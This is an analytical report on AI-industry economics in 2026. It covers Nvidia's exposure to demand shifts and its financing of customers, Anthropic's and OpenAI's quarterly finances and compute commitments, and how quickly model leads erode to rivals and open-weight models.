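Algorithms can strengthen or weaken Nvidia's position, depending on the hardware they suit. Researchers usually develop new methods on the chips they have and tune the software to those chips. FlashAttention, for example, needs a separate version for each kind of hardware. When researchers write the Nvidia version first, Nvidia's customers benefit first. However, Google trains its leading models on its own TPUs, so a developer can build a leading model without CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. If AI coding agents make it easy to rewrite software for another chip, CUDA will protect Nvidia much less.

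Custom chips pose little threat to TSMC and the memory makers, because most of these chips need the same factories and memory as Nvidia's. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, including large cloud companies. It is more exposed to algorithms that save memory, such as those that let a model store less information about the text it is working on.

### What a fall in demand would do to profits

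If better algorithms did reduce the demand for chips, the damage would depend on whether prices or quantities fell. Nvidia's latest quarter can serve as an example. It had $115.8 billion of revenue, $29.2 billion of production costs and $9.2 billion of other operating expenses:

| Change | Operating profit | Fall in profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $77.5 billion | – |
| A third fewer sales at the same price | $48.5 billion | 37% |
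| The same sales at a price one-third lower | $38.8 billion | 50% |

A fall in prices hurts Nvidia more than a similar fall in unit sales, because Nvidia still has to pay for every chip it makes. Supply cannot adjust quickly, so if demand fell, much of the initial effect would probably be on prices.

The first case is also too optimistic because it assumes that Nvidia can cut its production costs as soon as sales fall. Its $390 billion of supply commitments equal more than three years of production costs at the latest quarter's rate, or about two and a half years at the rate implied by its next forecast. Those commitments secure Nvidia's growth while demand is strong, but if demand weakened, Nvidia could have to pay for chips and memory that customers no longer wanted at the old price.

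The memory maker SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, when there was too much memory on the market. It is now expanding again, and plans to bring its M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026 and invest much more in 2027 (杨, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*). Its long-term agreements offer some protection against another glut, but how much depends on whether they fix prices as well as quantities.

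Large profits encourage chip suppliers to build factories that take years to finish, and suppliers cannot know how much computing power algorithms will need by then. A surplus of chips could therefore come from new factories, better algorithms or both.

### Nvidia's money in its customers' hands

Nvidia has also become one of the AI industry's main financiers. It spent $58.1 billion on shares in other companies in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The recipients include AI developers and companies that finance data centres. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

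Such an investment can come back to Nvidia as revenue. Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, which spends the money on Nvidia chips. Nvidia records $10 billion of revenue and about $7.5 billion of gross profit straight away. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost $2.5 billion to supply for shares valued at $10 billion. Both companies gain if the developer later finds enough paying customers, but otherwise the shares lose value and the developer stops buying chips. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, describes Nvidia as "double exposed" for this reason.

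The share purchases are too small to explain most of Nvidia's sales. Revenue over the same nine months was about $294 billion, so even if every dollar invested had come back as an order, those orders would have made up only about a fifth of it. But an investment from Nvidia can also help a company borrow from others, so more demand than that could depend on Nvidia's support.

Guarantees work similarly but need no money upfront. In one type of deal, Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum portion of a neocloud's capacity, which reassures the banks, and in return takes a share of the rental revenue above that minimum. If Nvidia guarantees 60% of a data centre's capacity and the neocloud rents out 90%, Nvidia pays nothing and earns a share of the rent on the extra 30%. If the neocloud rents out only 40%, Nvidia pays for the missing 20%. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the company gets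 "paid twice", once for the hardware and again through the rent (Fortune, 2026). She also stressed that independent lenders judge each deal for themselves.

In November 2026, Nvidia disclosed $118 billion of credit guarantees, most of them for the Ohio campus that OpenAI will use, and $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds. Together with its supply commitments, these total $540 billion. Much of this money is not yet at risk. The neocloud commitments begin only when the provider has secured financing and Nvidia has accepted the finished capacity, and the Ohio guarantees begin as the buildings come into service.

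Nvidia has also given some customers longer to pay. In the quarter to July 2026, the average time to collect payment rose from 45 days to 60, after staying between 43 and 46 days for two years. Customers' unpaid bills grew 64% to $63 billion while revenue grew 18%, so Nvidia's revenue ran further ahead of the cash it had received. Kress said the longer terms were for certain customers with good credit ratings on large agreements, so the change doesn't necessarily mean buyers were short of money.

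Announced deals are an even less reliable measure of demand. In September 2025, Nvidia pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as part of a plan to install 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the two companies still had not signed a definitive agreement more than two months later.

Nvidia's other customers increasingly depend on investors too. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon borrowed $194 billion between January and early July 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to *Nvidia's Risky Business* (Thompson, 2026). Thompson compares the boom with American railway building in the 1870s. Infrastructure can be useful even when its investors lose money. The Northern Pacific Railway eventually finished its line, but the bank that financed it collapsed in 1873 and the railway went bankrupt more than once.

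Nvidia has good reasons to support its customers in this way. Data centres, power supplies and AI services are worth more if they arrive together, so each company has reason to wait for the others to invest. Nvidia's support can get them all to invest. It also makes customers less likely to switch suppliers, since a neocloud that relies on an Nvidia guarantee would have to find someone else to back its debts.

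But chip sales can continue at this level only if the people and businesses that use AI eventually pay for them. Jacobides cites a BCG Institute estimate that the data centres planned outside China would need about $2.6 trillion a year in AI spending by 2030. Businesses would have to provide $1.8 trillion of that, including roughly $940 billion on top of their existing technology budgets, though many of them are buying AI hoping to spend less.

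## What model developers earn and how long an advantage lasts

Developers collect what users pay for AI models and pass much of it on to the owners of chips. Outsiders had to piece together developers' finances from leaks and press reports until 2026, when some developers published their accounts in the filings they needed to list their shares. Chinese developers did so in January, and Anthropic followed late in the year.

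### Where the money goes

A developer's largest costs are inference, research compute (here including final training runs) and staff. Inference costs grow with use, but a developer pays for research before a model earns anything. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of serving customers, has to cover the rest. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of three developers:

| | Anthropic, whole year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
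|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column is based on press reports of the company's projections. In it, compute makes up 70% of costs, and gross profit is $1.8 billion, less than half of the $4.1 billion spent on research compute.

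Anthropic's finances looked very different a year later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the compute bill for the first half of 2026, and Sacra's nine-month total implies about $9.9 billion for the third quarter. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports revenue and operating results from the amended filing. The remaining figures are calculated from these.

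| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Other operating costs | $3.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Operating result | –$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |

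Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, according to Parekh's *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (2026). The ratio later fell sharply, partly because research costs don't depend on the number of customers. A developer that triples its sales can spread the cost of the same training run over three times the revenue, which favours the developer with the most sales.

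The ratio rose again in the third quarter because demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked. The company used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. CoreWeave's highest quoted price was about twice that of its new long contracts. If Anthropic paid a similar premium, the owners of scarce chips received $2.5 billion more than they would have under long-term contracts. Saving that amount would have turned Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million into a profit of about $1.9 billion.

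The loss also includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and pay in shares, Anthropic's profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, and it grew because the company's value rose.

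OpenAI's finances are less clear and much weaker. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). That loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that pay included, OpenAI lost $1.35 for every dollar of revenue.

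Compute probably accounts for between half and two-thirds of OpenAI's spending. In 2025, the company had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its main compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times as much as in 2025 (Epoch AI). Spread evenly over the year, that would be $12.5 billion a quarter, which is 60% of the third quarter's adjusted costs and more than that quarter's revenue.

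### How long a model has to stay ahead

Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop, including experiments, and earns $0.5 billion of gross profit a month while no rival has anything as good. It needs a six-month lead to pay for itself. If a rival matches it after three months, the developer has recovered only $1.5 billion. Whether it recovers the rest depends on how much profit survives the competition and how long customers keep using the model:

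| Monthly profit kept after the rival arrives | Result if the model sells for 6 months | Result if it sells for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $0 | +$3.0 billion |
| Half | –$0.75 billion | +$0.75 billion |
| A third | –$1.0 billion | $0 |
| None | –$1.5 billion | –$1.5 billion |

The six-month column is closer to Anthropic's experience. Models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Customers move quickly to newer models, including those from the same developer, so each generation has little time to earn back its cost.

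The next generation also costs more to develop. If development costs rise 3.5× a year, as the cost of frontier training runs has, a successor six months later costs $5.6 billion. To repay that in six months, it has to earn about $0.94 billion a month, nearly twice what its predecessor needed.

Better algorithms lower the rival's costs. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, matching the $3 billion model three months later costs about $2.3 billion, or about $1.7 billion if it falls by a factor of 10. The rival may save more by skipping experiments that others have already done.

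But a rival that spends $1.7 billion on a model has to earn that back too, so it has a reason not to cut prices down to the cost of inference. Companies that host open-weight models have no such reason, because someone else paid for the training. A developer of closed models therefore has to watch how soon a good enough open-weight model appears.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index (Epoch AI). An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's index instead, and measures how much earlier a closed model had matched the score of each record-setting open-weight model. That lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to a low of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, then rose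 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model as of mid-2026.

By either index, the $3 billion model would face an open-weight equivalent before it paid for itself. The lag looks longer when measured by capability. Epoch AI puts the average gap in 2026 at 8 points, the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier had been gaining 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate closing 8 points would take about seven months. Either frontier models improved faster than that in 2026, or a few big releases briefly opened wide gaps.

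These indexes average many tests, but a customer may care about only one kind of work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will spread mainly in repetitive tasks, where a company needs a fixed level of ability at a low price. A closed model that leads by four months on the index could lose those customers at once but keep customers who use it for programming much longer.

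Other closed developers often trail the leader by less than open-weight developers do. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points on Epoch AI's index, which is less than two months of progress at the same pace. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Claude Opus 5.5 on several tests, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*.

### How methods reach rivals

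Publication has spread the most valuable method, the Transformer. Google researchers described it in a 2017 paper, and every leading developer now uses it, including Google's competitors. DeepMind also published the Chinchilla correction. Frontier developers now keep more of their methods private, but developers of open-weight models still publish many of theirs, so closed developers can copy those methods without publishing anything in return.

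Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws, co-founded Anthropic a year later. The scaling laws were public by then. The knowledge researchers bring to a new employer is mostly unpublished, such as which ideas failed and how to keep a large training run stable. Nobody has measured how much compute that knowledge saves.

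Distillation requires access only to a developer's product, not to its staff or papers. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service, and that some outside experts think much of this was distillation. Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was $33.2 billion (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026), so these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Distillers using the accounts Anthropic identified paid at most this much, because customers can also break the rules in other ways.

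A developer can prevent distillation by not selling its best model, but then it earns nothing from that model. If it does sell the model, it can hide the model's reasoning and block suspicious accounts, which slows imitators without stopping them.

Finally, rivals can work out a method for themselves once they know it works. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and described its method. DeepSeek had already pretrained the base model, and the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero could have run on 500 chips in about eight days. A method that researchers can add to an existing model is therefore unlikely to stay exclusive for long.

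An advantage in pretraining should last longer. A large run takes months, so a rival that starts from nothing after seeing a better model cannot match it within three months. A rival that does match it that soon had probably begun its own run earlier, with similar ideas. Short lags are therefore partly due to developers working in parallel, not only to copying.

### The case that bigger budgets stop paying

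In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that even a developer who keeps outspending everyone will eventually gain little from it. They simulate two developers who each start with a training budget of $1,000 a year. The frontier developer's budget grows 3.6× a year, while the "meek" developer's stays the same. Both train on the same kind of data and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. Chips double in performance about every two years, and better algorithms double effective compute about every eight months, according to a research brief on the paper from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026).

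The frontier model pulls ahead at first, but each further multiplication of compute reduces its loss by less, while the meek model is still making large improvements. The gap in loss peaks after roughly five years and then narrows, as Murray explains in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*.

A simplified calculation shows what the result depends on. Suppose the part of the loss that can still fall shrinks as a power α of effective compute. Better chips and algorithms together give the meek developer 4× more effective compute a year, and the frontier developer gets 3.6 times that, or 14.4×. After t years, the gap is proportional to

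4^(−αt) − 14.4^(−αt)

which is largest when t ≈ 0.51/α. Hoffmann and colleagues' loss equation implies an α of about 0.154 for well-balanced models, so the gap peaks after 3.3 years. With Kaplan and colleagues' 0.05, it peaks after ten. The five years in the full simulation lie between these, and would correspond to an α of about 0.1. So the peak itself is a solid consequence of diminishing returns, but its date is not.

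The gap also narrows slowly. With an α of 0.154, it doesn't fall to half its peak until about the ninth year. A developer that releases a new model every six months could release a dozen between the peak and that point, and profit from each.

The most doubtful assumption is that algorithms help everyone equally, because Gundlach's own later experiments showed that the largest gains depend on scale. With Forethought's rates in the formula (3.5× a year for the growing budget and 1.9× for the fixed one), the gap peaks only slightly later, at 3.7 years instead of 3.3, and is about 60% larger at its peak. But most of that scale dependence came from replacing LSTMs, so it probably exaggerates the large developer's advantage today.

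In the simulation, a budget that starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6× a year takes about ten years to reach $490 million, the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run. By then, the simulated gap has been shrinking for around five years. In reality, though, Karpathy's $73 model from 2026 only matched GPT-2, which came out seven years earlier. Even $1,000, about 14 times as much, does not buy a model close to those that businesses now pay billions of dollars to use.

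The simulation's results differ from what happens in the market because customers pay for finished tasks, not for lower loss, and small differences in reliability can greatly change how often a model finishes a long task. If a task has 500 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 0.7% of attempts, while one that is right 99.9% of the time succeeds in 61%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, which reduces the difference, but the more reliable model is still worth much more.

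The researchers acknowledge some of these limits. They note that two models can converge on a test because neither can score above 100%, and that small differences could matter a lot in competitive settings, where opponents keep investing. They are also unsure whether their results hold when models learn from synthetic data or go beyond imitating people, as they do in much of current post-training.

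Their argument works best for tasks that cheap models can already do. If a small model sorts customer emails well enough, a better one adds little. Lynch told Murray that businesses should treat scale "as a short-term strategy" and ask what they can build on the advantage before it fades.

### What could make an advantage last

A developer can stay ahead by regularly releasing something new, even if no single lead lasts long. Interconnects describes a cycle in which the best closed models make more valuable tasks possible, and open-weight models later make those tasks cheap. The developer earns its premium on the newest tasks and loses the old ones. Anthropic's reliance on models less than six months old fits this cycle. It also means the company can't cut research spending for long without losing the premium.

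Secret methods should help a developer repeat this, but Mertens and colleagues' estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to show how much the two companies gain from secrecy. The short lags suggest that any secrets they have give them a lead of months at most, unless they keep finding new ones.

Developers may keep customers longer through their products than through their models. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that half of a lead on benchmarks disappears in 6 to 12 months, whereas the cost of switching to another supplier lasts. A company that has connected a coding agent to its software, set its permissions and trained its staff would have to repeat that work with the new supplier. Interconnects suggests that closed developers could also train directly on user feedback, which makers of open-weight models rarely see because other companies run the models.

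Anthropic's customers have stayed and spent more. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left. If that ratio applies to quarterly revenue, those customers account for about $12.4 billion of the $17 billion.

But this figure could reflect growing demand rather than loyalty. Customers started small and models became more useful, so spending could have risen ninefold even if switching were easy. Many customers pay by use and have made no long commitment. Anthropic made 48% of its first-half revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where customers can also find rival models. The three companies collect fees on those sales as well as payment for compute, so Anthropic shares the customer relationship with them.

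Software may also be an unusually good market. Lorica points out that when programming becomes cheaper, companies build more software, while an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims. Anthropic's advantages in coding may be worth less in other kinds of work.

### What happened to prices and market shares in 2026

No single measure of market share covers all AI models, but the revenues of the two largest independent developers show how quickly positions can change. Both sets of third-quarter figures are for July to September:

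| | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue | about $3.4 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Anthropic's share of the total | 29% | 63% | 63% |

OpenAI lost its lead in revenue within a year, even though it had more users, more compute and a better-known product. This is evidence against strong lock-in. However, the company that overtook it was another developer of closed models, not a company hosting cheap open-weight models.

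Accounting differences exaggerate Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the table. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners, while Dina notes that OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. If Anthropic left out marketplace sales, and they were still 48% of the total, its third-quarter revenue would be $8.8 billion, less than OpenAI's. But a fair adjustment would remove only the partners' cut, so Anthropic was probably still ahead.

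Anthropic's share then stopped rising. The company's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models being weaker relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Astra came out only in September, so it can explain little of the quarter's total, but OpenAI ended September with annualized revenue of $50 billion, 25% above its average for the quarter. New models, aggressive price cuts and more work on agents all contributed, but the figures do not show how much each mattered.

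Price competition has not yet hurt Anthropic much. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or 3.4% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. The compute shortage hurt more, since even a $2.5 billion premium on short-term contracts would be about four times the loss from lower prices.

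A leading developer could charge well above its costs in 2026, even though open-weight models were four months behind, but it had to give up much of the gain to get enough chips. On their own adjusted measures, Anthropic earned $2.5 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion, for a combined loss of $8.4 billion on $27 billion of revenue. Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in a quarter that ended less than a month later.

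### Long commitments and short leads

To avoid buying compute at short notice again, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending over as much as two decades, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. Another $150–175 billion of expected compute payments lies outside that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Long contracts lower the price of each chip-hour, but Anthropic has to choose the quantity 12 to 18 months before it needs the capacity. At the recent pace, today's models will have been replaced two or three times by then.

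About $70 billion of the $895 billion falls due within a year. Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year at the third quarter's level, so it has to keep growing. If the $70 billion were its whole compute bill and compute again took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $121 billion in annual revenue, or 1.8 times the current pace. At the third quarter's growth rate, it would reach a pace of $121 billion a year in less than five months.

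If growth stopped instead, the company could still pay for a while, because it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Some deals are also easier to leave than others. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Other contracts require minimum payments no matter how little capacity Anthropic uses.

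If computing power stays scarce, these contracts could also protect Anthropic's position, because a rival with an equally good model might not find enough computing power to run it.
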